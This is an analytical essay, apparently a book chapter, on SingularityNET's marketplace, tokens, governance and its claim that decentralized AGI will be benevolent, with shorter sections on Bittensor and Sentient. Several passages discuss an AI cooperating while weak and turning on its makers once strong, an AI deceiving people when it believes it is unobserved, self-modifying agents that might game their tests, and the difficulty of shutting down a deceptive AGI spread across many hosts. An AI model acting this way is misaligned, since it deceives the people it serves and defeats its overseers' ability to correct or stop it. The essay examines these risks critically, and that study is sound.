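In December 2017 SingularityNET raised $36 million by selling a token called AGI. This was more than Goertzel had once sought for OpenCog. Customers would use the token to buy AI services, and holders would use it to vote. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) reported that 500 million tokens would go on sale and that Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot Sophia had announced the sale at a conference in Lisbon.

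finews.asia's *Swiss Firm Breaks Crypto Record* reported that the whole sale took 66 seconds. SingularityNET's own email, reposted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs*, is less dramatic. For 24 hours from 21 December, each buyer could spend at most 5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The project then lifted the limit, and the remaining tokens sold in 66 seconds. More than 4,000 people took part, and would-be buyers had registered demand for over $360 million.

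This shows how much people wanted the token during a boom in which such sales raised roughly $3.5 billion in a year. It is weak evidence of demand for the services, since the marketplace was still in testing in 2019. The sale also eased Goertzel's long shortage of money. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, he wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

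### One request, from order to payment

SingularityNET's 2017 white paper, quoted in Bitcoin Magazine, said AI agents would be able to exchange work and subcontract to one another. Suppose an engineer in Leeds wants a two-page English briefing on a long Japanese report about dam safety. She hires a manager agent, which subcontracts work to three others. The prices in this example are invented.

| Agent | Job | Price in tokens |
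|---|---|---|
| Translator | Turns the report into English | 6 |
| Summariser | Cuts it to two pages | 3 |
| Checker | Compares the summary with the translation | 2 |
| Manager | Takes the order, hires the others and delivers the briefing | 4 |

The job would run as follows:

1. The manager looks for translators in the registry, a smart contract that lists the services on the network. SingularityNET's code lets customers search it by organisation, service name or tag. One translator charges 6 tokens and has a good reputation. Another charges 4 and has a poor one, so the manager picks the first.
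2. The engineer deposits 15 tokens in the Multi-Party Escrow, a smart contract that holds customers' money, and sends the manager her order with a signed promise to pay.
3. The manager makes similar promises to the other three agents, which do the work on their owners' ordinary computers. The blockchain handles only the listing and the money.
4. The checker notices that the summary gives the wrong year for a crack in the dam, and the summariser corrects it.
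5. Each agent shows its signed promise to the escrow contract and collects its tokens. The manager receives 15, pays out 11 and keeps 4.

The signed promises save money because Ethereum charges a fee for each transaction. If the engineer orders a hundred briefings, she signs a new promise each time for the running total: 15 tokens, then 30, and so on up to 1,500. The manager cashes only the last one, so the blockchain records a few transactions instead of a hundred. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives lower fees as the reason SingularityNET added this method.

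The engineer still takes a risk, because she signs her promise to pay before she sees the briefing. If the briefing is nonsense, she can stop ordering, but the contract won't refund her. The checker's reliability also depends on its owner. Someone who owns both the checker and the summariser has a reason to make the checker approve everything.

### How reputation scores work

Customers therefore need some way to tell good agents from bad ones. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018), in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, proposed one that builds on an earlier design for SingularityNET. In its simplest form, an agent's score for a period is a weighted average of its customers' ratings:

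score = Σ(F × G × R) / Σ(G × R)

F is a customer's rating, from −1 to 1, G is what the customer paid, and R is the customer's own reputation. Suppose three customers each pay the translator 10 tokens. A customer with a reputation of 0.8 rates it 1, and two little-known customers with reputations of 0.1 rate it −1. A plain average would be −0.33, but the weighted score is (8 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.6. A rival therefore can't easily ruin the translator's reputation by opening two new accounts and rating it badly.

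The system then averages the scores over time, which keeps reputations stable but also makes them slow to reflect cheating. An agent that scores 1 for eleven months and then cheats everyone for a month, scoring −1, still has a reputation of 0.83. Kolonin and colleagues suggest counting recent ratings more heavily. This would help, but honest agents would also lose reputation faster after one bad month.

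SingularityNET's designers intended its reputation system partly as an answer to rule by the rich, with influence depending on reputation earned from others. But their formula also gives more weight to ratings from customers who pay more. A wealthy owner could open many accounts, have them buy from one another to build up their reputations, and then have them rate his agent highly. Because he would be paying himself, this would cost him little more than the fees.

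Kolonin and colleagues say their method resists such tricks better than existing systems. In a trial on Steemit, a blockchain-based social network, the scores matched what they expected from members' histories. This suggests the method works in ordinary use, but the trial didn't test it against people trying to cheat. The plain version of the calculation gave a few members very high scores and nearly everyone else zero, so they used logarithms to spread the scores out.

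Reputation is a much easier form of supervision than the one Goertzel and Pitt described in 2012, in which AGIs would inspect one another's minds. A customer rating a translation only needs to know whether it was good, so an agent that does good work for bad reasons gets the same score as an honest one. The 2024 review found that SingularityNET was still working on its reputation system and on a common language in which agents could describe what they do, what they charge and what they need. Without such a language, the manager in Leeds would need a programmer to connect each new translator.

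### From a marketplace to general intelligence

Goertzel wanted the network to join separate AI programs together as well as provide translations. In 2017 he complained to Verdict AI that AI came in narrow programs that each did one thing, such as playing Go, driving a car or checking for credit card fraud. SingularityNET's early documentation predicted that payments through smart contracts would let diverse AIs integrate into "a single dynamic intelligence".

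Kolonin and colleagues describe this as one possible route to AGI and suggest how it might work. Any learning system with many parts has to work out which parts contributed to a good result. In a marketplace, payments and ratings could do this. If briefings that use a careful checker sell better, managers will hire that checker more often and its owner can afford to improve it. Over millions of jobs, combinations of agents that work well would spread without anyone designing them. They acknowledge that the argument is partly circular, because judging each agent's contribution well requires AI. They propose using simple rules for the simple cases and improving them as the network gets smarter.

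The idea isn't absurd, since a human economy can do things that no single person can, such as build an airliner. But the people in an economy can learn new jobs, while a program that only translates will still only translate after a million jobs. When customers want something new, a programmer has to notice and write an agent for it, so the general intelligence comes from the programmer. Defenders might compare the agents to neurons, which are also simple, but a brain constantly adjusts the connections between its neurons, whereas these agents exchange finished documents and get an occasional rating. I don't think anything in the theory explains how such coarse feedback would produce a mind.

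Large language models have also weakened the commercial case. One model can now translate the dam report, summarise it and check the summary, so the engineer has less need for a market in narrow tools. Goertzel's other bet, on an economy of AI agents paying one another, has done better. He told Shapira that the idea seemed "kind of fanciful" in 2017 and that everyone now accepts it as the future. "Everyone" is too strong, but agents that delegate work to other agents are now common. Their spread doesn't show that anyone needs SingularityNET, though, because a company that supplies all the agents itself can run them without a token.

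### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel plans to build AGI with Hyperon, a new version of OpenCog, rather than rely on the marketplace alone to produce it. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps similar principles to the original but replaces most of the software. The AGI would run on a decentralized network, where no single owner could switch it off. In the dam example, a Hyperon agent could be the manager and would work out for itself what a briefing requires and whom to hire.

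Hyperon still keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, and its programmers write in a new language, MeTTa, that makes it easy for a program to rewrite itself. Hyperon combines logical reasoning, neural networks and programs that evolve through trial and error. The 2023 paper *OpenCog Hyperon* argues that human-level AGI has many interdependent parts and that simple designs, including current large language models and anything centred on them, won't achieve it.

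Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* introduces OmegaClaw as the first Hyperon product that an ordinary person can easily chat with. It is built around a language model, which it runs in a loop so that it can act, see the result and act again. It also records its actions and the reasons for them in the AtomSpace. If a user rejected a hotel in March because of the noise, OmegaClaw should be able to find that reason in June. It can modify its own code, and its developers now have it try changes on a copy of itself first, so that a bad change doesn't break the original.

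Goertzel's position is consistent, because he doesn't expect OmegaClaw to reach human level with today's models. He thinks the models will need a different way of learning. Developers normally train a neural network by backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers to work out how to adjust each weight. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Goertzel's team is working on an alternative called predictive coding, which he hopes will let a model keep learning during a conversation.

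Goertzel told Shapira that far more capability had "popped out" of OmegaClaw than he thought he was putting in, but that it didn't necessarily show up on benchmarks. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (August 2026), he called OmegaClaw "not yet an AGI" and admitted that his team had no set of tests for measuring its progress towards general intelligence. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement and "ASI" for artificial superintelligence.) Until his team builds such tests, the main evidence of OmegaClaw's capability is Goertzel's own impression, and he has been hoping for this result for decades.

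He proposed building the tests and then using them in a loop. A group of OmegaClaw agents would add one new mechanism from his research papers, such as a better way of directing attention, and compare the new version with the old one on problems neither had seen. They would keep the mechanism only if it helped. The tests would include mazes, a virtual science laboratory and a garden for robots. If an agent got lost in a maze, the testers could give it a perfect map. If it then found its way, the problem had been its own map rather than its planning.

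In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt wanted early self-improvement to be slow and to involve people. The 2026 plan partly follows this. People would choose the direction, reject changes that trouble them and help when the agents get stuck, but the agents would do most of the coding and testing, and needing less human time would count as progress. Goertzel accepts that the self-improvement loop might stall or that the tests might be too easy to game. Hyperon is further along than its predecessor was. He says his team spent three years on software that can run it at large scale, which "now basically works", and is now rebuilding its older prototypes on that software.

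### Who uses the marketplace?

Figures for the token are much easier to find than figures for paying customers. Some of the earliest services came from the founders' own projects. SingularityNET (2019), the revised white paper, lists services then under development for robots, including face recognition, gaze tracking and a dialogue engine based on OpenCog. The project planned to use them with Sophia. Later that year it announced a new test version of the marketplace that would accept PayPal, and hoped for "massive adoption" in 2019 and 2020, according to a text that The Bitcoin Street Journal reposted.

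The marketplace was still operating in October 2026, but apparently not as the white paper had described. According to AI Agent Store, a directory that checked SingularityNET's site that month, developers or users choose the services and their order, manage the payments and review the results. In the dam example, the engineer would have to do the manager's job herself. A directory entry is weak evidence, though this one is based on the project's own description.

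More is known about use of Fetch.ai's agent platform, which became SingularityNET's partner in 2024. Fetch.ai has advertised 2.7 to 3 million agents. *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026) reports that an audit by Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha found about 36,000 active agents in the platform's directory, little more than 1% of the advertised number. The advertised number seems to include agents that were registered but never used. Hayes also reports 34 million transactions on the network in 2025, but a transaction can be a transfer between two investors that involves no AI.

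The audit, *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), also proposes improvements. Customers would describe what they want in ordinary language and get a list of agents ranked by ability, reputation, price and availability. Agents would keep their reputation scores when they moved between platforms, and smart contracts would enforce promises about service. SingularityNET had set out to provide much of this nine years earlier, and its partner's platform evidently still lacked it.

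### The token merger and Ocean's exit

In March 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data, formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and agreed to combine their tokens into one called ASI. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that they renamed Fetch.ai's existing token, FET, rather than creating a new one. Holders of SingularityNET's and Ocean's tokens could exchange them for FET at fixed rates. The exchange was voluntary, most trading sites kept listing the token as FET, and each foundation kept its own governance. A fourth project, CUDOS, which rents out computing power, joined that September.

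Goertzel joked to Shapira that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI". Forming a single organisation also proved harder than creating the token. Ocean left in October 2025, saying it wanted independent funding and control over its own token. By then, holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN tokens, and some 37,000 blockchain addresses held the rest.

The parting was bitter. According to Hayes, Ocean said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens belonging to oceanDAO, a separate body, and that the alliance cared more about show than about products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed this account. Unchained reported findings by the analysis firm Bubblemaps that Ocean seemed to have converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET. By 14 October, nearly 270 million of those FET, worth $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private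 dealer. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of unauthorised transfers and offered a $250,000 reward for information about who controlled oceanDAO's funds. Holders usually move tokens to an exchange before selling them, but the transfers don't prove that the tokens were sold or that any sale was improper.

The software had carried out each transfer correctly, and the public ledger let outsiders follow the tokens within days. But the partners disagreed about who had been entitled to move the tokens, which the ledger couldn't show.

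The remaining partners are building their own blockchain, ASI:Chain, whose smart contracts use MeTTa. *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that its designers want it to support billions of agents. According to Hayes, the chain was still in development at the end of July 2026. Goertzel expected it to launch around the end of the year. At the time of his interview with Shapira, the alliance's token had a market value of $541 million, which can rise or fall without any change in how many people use the services.

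### Which parts are decentralized?

Decentralization is a matter of degree, and SingularityNET has gone further with some parts than with others.

| Part | What many people share | What a few people control |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Anyone can copy and change Hyperon and OmegaClaw | Goertzel leads the foundations behind the main versions |
| Hosting | Providers run agents on their own computers, and public blockchains handle payments | Each agent's owner can alter it or switch it off |
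| Funding | Thousands of people bought tokens in 2017 | The project set aside a stock of tokens to pay developers |
| Governance | Token holders vote on major decisions | The Foundation runs the network from day to day |

The code is the most open part. If Goertzel lost interest or changed his mind, other people could continue from what he has published. This openness is limited because OmegaClaw depends on language models, and a user who connects it to a company's closed model needs that company's continued permission.

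Governance is the least decentralized part of the network. SingularityNET's founders always said that the Foundation would oversee it at first. The documents of NuNet, a related project, describe a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative" under democratic control as something SingularityNET aims to become "when matured". Neither the founders nor the documents give a date, so the promise resembles OpenAI's promises to share its technology later. But people who distrust the Foundation can already take the code and leave, which OpenAI's critics couldn't do with GPT-4.

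Goertzel's plans for customers could also separate the network's users from those who govern it. He described to Shapira a professional who pays perhaps $500 a month for an AI assistant, while software converts the dollars into tokens. This would be convenient, but the professional would hold no tokens and so have no vote.

By 2026 Goertzel had concluded that the project needed much more computing power and more people. He is therefore starting OpenBGI (for "beneficial general intelligence"), which will have a for-profit and a nonprofit arm and will probably be the largest user of SingularityNET's network. He told Shapira that OpenBGI is set up "the way I think OpenAI should have been set up". His team is trying to write agreements that would stop the for-profit arm from squashing the nonprofit once AGI arrives. OpenAI also began its for-profit company under a nonprofit's control, so OpenBGI's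 independence will depend on what those agreements say and who can change them.

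## SingularityNET's claim that decentralization makes AGI benevolent

SingularityNET's founders hoped for a marketplace that no company owned, and they expected an AGI that grew out of such a network to treat people better than one built by a company or an army. In its 2019 white paper, SingularityNET made it a key goal that its technology be "benevolent by human standards". When the project formed its alliance with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in 2024, Goertzel called it imperative that no party with "biased interests" own and control AGI, in a press release carried by wallstreet-online, *Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*.

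The claim that decentralization makes AGI benevolent goes further than the argument about power. An AGI could be kind or indifferent to people whether a single company owns it or nobody does.

### The argument in steps

Goertzel and his colleagues made the argument in pieces over several years. The pieces fit together like this:

1. An AGI will get its values mainly from the people who build, teach and use it, and from the work they give it.
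2. A company or an army has narrow interests, so its AGI will learn narrow values.
3. An open network lets all kinds of people take part, and it can pay extra for work that benefits humanity.
4. An AGI that grows out of an open network will therefore probably have better values.

SingularityNET concludes only that decentralization makes AGI more likely to be benevolent. Goertzel and Pitt had already given up on guarantees in 2012, so the possibility that an open network might still produce a bad AGI is not an objection to this claim.

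Goertzel attacked narrow ownership in his 2015 review of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had imagined a very tightly controlled international AGI project whose scientists might have to live cut off from the world, and wrote that it might in principle employ only one scientist. Goertzel called this way of thinking "Friendly AI vanguardism". He quoted Hruy Tsegaye, who later helped build the petition for transparent AI, as warning that people with guns and money would control the chosen few. CardanoCube's *About SingularityNET* raises a commercial version of the same worry, that independent developers usually earn most by selling their tools to a big technology company, which concentrates control further.

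But an owner with narrow interests can still give its AI broad work. A company that sells one assistant to nurses, plumbers and schoolchildren hears from a very varied public. A defender would reply that the company still decides which behaviour to reward, and that it will reward flattery if flattered customers stay longer. This version of the premise is stronger because it blames what the owner rewards, not who takes part. However, somebody also has to decide what to reward in an open market, and by default the paying customers do.

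### Why Goertzel expects a well-raised AGI to be kind

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paper clips. Goertzel thought the words "in principle" made this claim nearly useless. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He thought the relevant question was which minds people will actually make. Those minds will start from systems that people have built and taught, and their experience of the world will then shape them.

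This is a good reply to anyone who treats an AGI as a random mind, but it doesn't show that the AGI will be kind. A process that isn't random can still favor harmful behavior, as when people breed and train dogs to fight.

Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel couldn't rule this out but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying it in AIs less intelligent than people, to learn when they turn on their makers and whether a close relationship with those makers prevents it. Such a study would test the first premise, but it would be hard to run. An AI that behaves well only while it is weak would pass any ordinary test, so the researchers would have to give it a convincing chance to get away with misbehaving.

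Another of Bostrom's examples is a machine that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel thought this refuted simple designs that give an AI a formula to maximise. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps revising its goals as it grows. Such an AI could absorb human values by living among people, much as a child does. He conceded that it might still learn the wrong lessons, but his reply doesn't address the possibility that it might understand perfectly what people meant by a smile and not care. His own software is also closer to Bostrom's picture than this suggests. He described OpenCog as far more goal-driven than any human being, though he added that its formal goals only guide what it does.

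Goertzel agreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a human-level AGI that can freely rewrite itself will probably abandon its original goals, and he agreed in part that its new goals would have little to do with human values. But he did not think this would probably end the human race. The bigger difficulty for his position is why the effects of a good upbringing would last if the goals people give an AGI are unlikely to. He answered that explicit goals are only scaffolding, and that people should build AGIs that are cooperative by nature. Such an AGI would stay open to other people's reactions and be less likely to develop absurd versions of its early goals. He called his overall optimism an intuition and admitted that he could prove neither it nor its opposite.

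Competition makes this harder. Goertzel argued in the same review that in a struggle between superintelligent AGIs, the winners would be those willing to create successors very unlike themselves, which would put an AGI that insisted on passing on its values at a disadvantage. He thought such a simple struggle unlikely, and competing for customers is milder than competing for power. But an owner who replaces a scrupulous agent with one that sells better is also giving up values for a competitive advantage, on a smaller scale.

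In the 2019 white paper, SingularityNET described one direct attempt to raise an AI well. Its researchers planned to give OpenCog, speaking through the robot Sophia, a model of the thoughts, feelings and motives of the person it was talking to. They believed Sophia would need this to express unconditional love genuinely. For example, if a man mentioned that his brother had died, the robot would infer how he felt and respond to that. A con artist needs the same skill, so the project would also have had to show that the robot would use it to help people.

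### Paying for good works

In a market, developers build what buyers will pay for. A lender might offer 500 tokens for an agent that finds people desperate enough to accept a ruinous loan, while a clinic can afford only 50 for one that reads X-rays. Most developers would then work for the lender, no matter how many kind people belong to the network.

SingularityNET's designers had a remedy for this, which Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET* summarises from the white paper. They would set aside a percentage of the network's tokens as a fund of "benefit tokens". Each month voters would receive benefit votes to nominate tasks and choose among them. Once voters approved a task, such as research into curing a disease, any agent that could do it and had a high enough rating would earn benefit tokens for doing it. If voters approved reading X-rays for poor clinics, the fund could add 500 tokens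 to the 50 a clinic paid, which would give developers a reason to build X-ray readers.

The designers also planned some protection against bad voters. Only votes from members above a minimum reputation would count, and the Foundation would have to approve every change the members voted for.

SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a 2024 review of its governance, is the best evidence of what the project built. Two members of its elected Supervisory Council wrote most of it, together with a member of their task force and a Foundation employee.

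| | What the project proposed | What it had in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for beneficial work | A share of tokens for tasks that voters consider beneficial | No such share of newly issued tokens, but 30% for a grants programme, Deep Funding |
| Votes on benefit | Votes every month on which tasks to support | Apparently none, though members voted on grants |
| Votes on the network | Votes on minor changes first, then major ones, with a 65% majority needed from the fifth year | One token, one vote, in ballots that only the Foundation could start |
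| Reputation | No vote for members below a minimum | 3% of new tokens for a reputation fund, which the Foundation controlled |

Deep Funding came closest to the original idea, and it paid outside developers. But its stated purpose was to put AI tools on the platform and to give AGI more general skills. A more capable planning program would qualify for funding whether people later used it for good or for harm. The Foundation also approved Deep Funding's individual expenses and received half of all the new tokens. Members had voted for this split, but their vote was only advisory.

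In the Blueprint's prologue, the council's members wrote that SingularityNET was putting more and more money into development and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety". They complained that nobody was asking what "beneficial" meant, or beneficial for whom. They weren't neutral, since they had recently opposed the Foundation in a major vote, but they gave details that the Foundation could easily have contradicted. The Foundation's new ethics initiative was still looking for money and seemed to have no binding power, and nobody oversaw the safety of the Foundation's decisions about AGI.

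Defenders can point out that the network has attracted useful work without any benefit tokens. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) lists medical research and translation among the network's applications, and mentions Rejuve, a spin-off that uses AI to study ageing. Defenders can also cite *Token-Based Platform Governance* (Abadi and Brunnermeier, 2024), which shows in a model that a platform with its own token has less reason to exploit its users, because exploiting them reduces what it earns from issuing tokens. If the token only pays for services, however, this works only if the platform can commit to not diluting it later, and SingularityNET did later issue more tokens. The model also covers only how a platform treats its own users, whereas the lender in the example is a satisfied user who harms people outside the network.

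The token's price is also a poor guide to benevolence. Mafrur cites studies in which some AI-related tokens gained 41% or more in the two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so their holders profited from the success of a closed competitor.

### Five holders against eight thousand

Benefit votes would have let voters decide what counts as beneficial, so it matters whose votes count. Suppose five investors hold 12 million tokens each, 8,000 ordinary members hold 4,000 each, and the network has to choose between funding trading software and funding malaria research. All five investors want trading software, and every ordinary member who votes wants malaria research.

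| Ordinary members who vote | Tokens for trading software | Tokens for malaria research | Share for trading software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 60 million | 32 million | 65.2% |
| 4,000 | 60 million | 16 million | 78.9% |
| 800 | 60 million | 3.2 million | 94.9% |

Even if every member votes, the five investors outvote 8,000 people and clear the 65% threshold that was meant to protect minorities. If only a tenth of the members vote, the result looks like overwhelming support, although 800 of the 805 voters opposed it. Requiring a minimum reputation would change either result only if the investors had behaved badly.

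Real votes are hard to judge for the same reason. According to CoinJournal's *SingularityDAO community approves merger with SelfKey and Cogito Finance*, 94.7% of token holders at SingularityDAO, one of the spin-offs, approved a merger, with over 15 million tokens in favour. If the percentage counts tokens, as is usual, the result could reflect broad support or something like the last row of the table. The number of voters is known for the Supervisory Council election. Fewer than 100 people took part, and the council's members wrote that they had no idea why so few people voted.

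SingularityNET's most important recent vote was on merging its token with its partners' tokens. The Foundation negotiated the deal in private, announced it and then called the vote. Members could accept or reject the deal but not amend it, and they had to vote before they could read the combined body's constitution. The council publicly disagreed with the Foundation. Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024) announced the result on 16 April. To find out whether a few large holders decided the outcome, one would need to know how many tokens each voting wallet held and which wallets belonged to the same person.

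Defenders make several fair points. Members of this network at least get a vote, which a company's customers don't. The Foundation can also refuse a change, so a billionaire can't simply buy a majority and turn the network to his own ends. But that power leaves the final decision to a small group, the kind of arrangement Goertzel and Pitt distrusted. The council saw decentralization as gradual, with the Foundation handing over powers as the community learns to use them. It praised the Ambassador Program, a volunteer body that anyone can join, where influence comes from work done and not from tokens. However, the Ambassadors received 0.5% of the new tokens, didn't control their own wallet and had no say in the Foundation's decisions.

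The council also listed other ways of voting, including quadratic voting, in which a member's votes grow with the square root of the tokens he spends. Each investor in the example would then have about 3,460 votes and each ordinary member about 63, so the members would win by roughly 506,000 votes to 17,000. But if each investor secretly split his tokens among 3,000 accounts of 4,000 tokens, the investors would again have 65.2% of the votes. Quadratic voting therefore works only if the network can check that every account belongs to a different person.

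### Could anyone stop it?

Suppose an AGI on the network begins to deceive its customers, and 2,000 people in sixty countries run copies of it. A company running the AGI on its own servers could shut them down. On a network without an owner, someone would have to persuade 2,000 people to switch off their copies, including those making money from them.

The timing makes this worse. In the Blueprint, SingularityNET described a deep urgency to fully decentralize control of its core systems before AGI arrived. If it succeeded, it would give up its central means of stopping an AGI just as it came to need one. The council's remedy was an ethics and safety body with the power to enforce its decisions. That body would have to be able to override the owners of individual machines, which would bring back some central control.

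Defenders reply that an off switch is also a way to seize control, because whoever holds it can threaten to use it. A dictator who captured a company's servers would also capture its AGI. In 2015 Goertzel also hoped that open development would lead to a balanced field of AGIs that had to coordinate with one another. He called it debatable whether this would prevent disasters better than a single project, but guessed that it would. Such a balance gives little protection in a hard takeoff, as he and Pitt had conceded, or if the AGIs share a flaw, as Bostrom pointed out.

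He also still liked the idea of an AGI Nanny. He admitted that it would in a sense be a police state, but thought compassionate ethics and material abundance would make it unlike any in history. But someone would first have to make the Nanny benevolent, and the argument was supposed to explain how an AGI would become benevolent.

In practice the problem is some way off, because identifiable people still run much of the system. Ocean Protocol left the alliance by resigning from a limited company, Superintelligence Alliance, whose directors then sought legal advice. A court can give orders to a company's directors, which makes them easier to restrain than a network with no owner.

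### "The right hands"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk quickly backed him, and Hassabis did so more cautiously. Two days later Goertzel (2026) replied in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that much of this was reasonable. He agreed that the risks were real and that people were building AI without enough care, but he thought that sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism.

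He explained this by saying that people evolved to look after both themselves and their group, and that they deceive themselves about how well they manage it. In his theory of evil, every mind has to balance a drive to protect its own identity against a drive to go beyond what it has been. Evil happens when either drive goes too far, usually because of a struggle with others over limited resources. He said this can happen to individuals, companies, nations, and groups of people and AIs together, and that it had happened to him more than once. He concluded that the world doesn't divide into good guys and bad guys, so the lesson isn't to get AGI into the right hands.

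Like Hibbard's question about Dr. Good, this is a reason not to trust any one laboratory. But it also weakens the claim that an open network will produce a benevolent AGI. SingularityNET is itself a group of people and AIs who compete for a limited supply of tokens, so by Goertzel's account it can go wrong in the same way as Anthropic or OpenAI. He could answer that when one member of a network goes wrong, the others can still resist. If so, decentralization limits the harm from bad values, which is a more modest benefit than giving an AGI good values.

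### What the claim would need to show

To test the claim, SingularityNET would first have to define "beneficial" clearly enough that two outsiders judging the same project would usually agree. It could then publish how much of the network's income goes to work that meets the definition, and how much would have gone there without any subsidy. Comparing the two amounts would show whether benefit tokens moved developers to more beneficial work, such as from a lender's project to a clinic's.

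That would still be evidence about the work, not the AGI. To test the AGI itself, researchers could train two copies of the same system, one with tasks and ratings from a single company and the other with tasks and ratings from a wide range of people. They could then compare how the copies behave in situations new to both, including some in which deceiving people would be advantageous and the system has evidence that nobody is watching. If the second copy didn't behave better, that would be evidence against the first premise, at least for systems of that kind.

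The network would also need to show that it can correct itself. It could release a harmless test agent, let many hosts copy it, and measure how long members take to find and stop every copy. In 2024 the council proposed an even easier check, which was whether an independent body within the network had stopped at least one Foundation project on grounds of ethics or safety.

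## Other decentralized ventures: Bittensor, Sentient and training over the internet

SingularityNET mostly connects existing AI programs. Bittensor and several groups that train models over the internet have tried to decentralize AI development, and Sentient pays developers to build in the open. They all object to a few companies controlling the most powerful AI, but they differ on what should replace that control.

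### Bittensor: paying by score

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays strangers for AI work in its own token, TAO. According to Fortune (2025), its co-founder Jacob Steeves talked in 2024 about creating a supercomputer bigger than any government or company could build centrally. This is a case for shared control that doesn't depend on having many AIs. If the network trained a single AGI on such a supercomputer, that AGI might dominate all other AIs.

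Bittensor consists of "subnets", each a market for one kind of work, such as translation or data storage. People called miners do the work, and validators score it. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its supporters have locked up. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that 41% of a subnet's new tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to whoever created the subnet.

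Suppose two miners, Ann and Ben, translate documents, and one of the three validators is secretly Ben's friend.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for Ann | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest validator A | 45% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Honest validator B | 35% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ben's friend | 20% | 0 | 1 |

For each miner, the network finds the median score, counting validators by stake. The median is 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben. The network cuts any higher score down to the median, so the friend's 1 for Ben becomes 0.3. It then weights the scores by stake and adds them up:

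- Ann: 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.56
- Ben: 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.255

Ann therefore gets 69% of the miners' tokens and Ben gets 31%. Without the cut, Ben would have got almost 40%. But if his friend held 60% of the stake, the friend's scores would be the medians, and Ben would get everything.

Validators earn more when their scores stay close to the median. This discourages favouritism, but it also means that validators earn less when their scores reflect a fault the others missed, and that they can earn easily by copying other people's scores.

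Lui and Sun studied nearly two years of records from 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, so a small group could have done what Ben's friend does in the example. Miners' rewards also correlated much more strongly with their own stake (roughly 0.5 to 0.8) than with the trust scores that validators gave them (0.1 to 0.3). Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

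Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI firm. Their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets. A validator's wallet can also represent many supporters, so the stake may be shared more widely than the figures suggest, though the validator still decides the scores. Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet. As with quadratic voting, a rich holder could get around the cap by splitting tokens among several wallets.

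A dispute in 2026 raised doubts about who controls the whole network. In April, Covenant AI, which had used Bittensor to train a large language model, announced that it was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) explains that three people jointly managed the network's upgrades. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said that Steeves controlled the three in practice, had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets, and had sold tokens to pressure the company. Steeves didn't address these accusations in his public replies, but proposed tying ownership of a subnet to how long its team commits to locking up its tokens. Dare was a party to the dispute, so his account of Steeves's motives calls for caution. Still, a network whose upgrades depend on three people falls far short of the promise that nobody controls it.

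### Sentient: tracing open models

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't easily charge for their use or see what people do with them. Sentient is trying to solve this problem, which Bittensor doesn't address. The nonprofit Sentient Foundation (2026) also treats openness as a way to share control. In its launch statement, it said it wanted to prevent any single entity from controlling AGI, and cited Linux as a precedent.

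Its technical proposal is called OML, for "open, monetizable and loyal". *OML* (2024) describes a version that works like this:

1. The owner invents secret questions with odd answers and trains the model to give them. For example, the model might learn to answer "violet ladder" when somebody asks which heron lives in the piano.
2. A company that wants to run the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to report every use to a platform, which issues permissions and keeps a log.
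3. Independent checkers send the secret questions to public AI services.
4. If a service replies "violet ladder" and the log has no matching permission, the company has broken its licence and loses money from its deposit.

This method catches a violation only after it has happened, which *OML* calls "next-day security". It could work well against a business that serves the public and has a deposit to lose. But it can't catch a group that downloads the weights and designs a virus on its own computers, because checkers can't send questions to that copy of the model. "Loyal" here means that the owner can enforce the licence, so a loyal model may still help with a harmful request.

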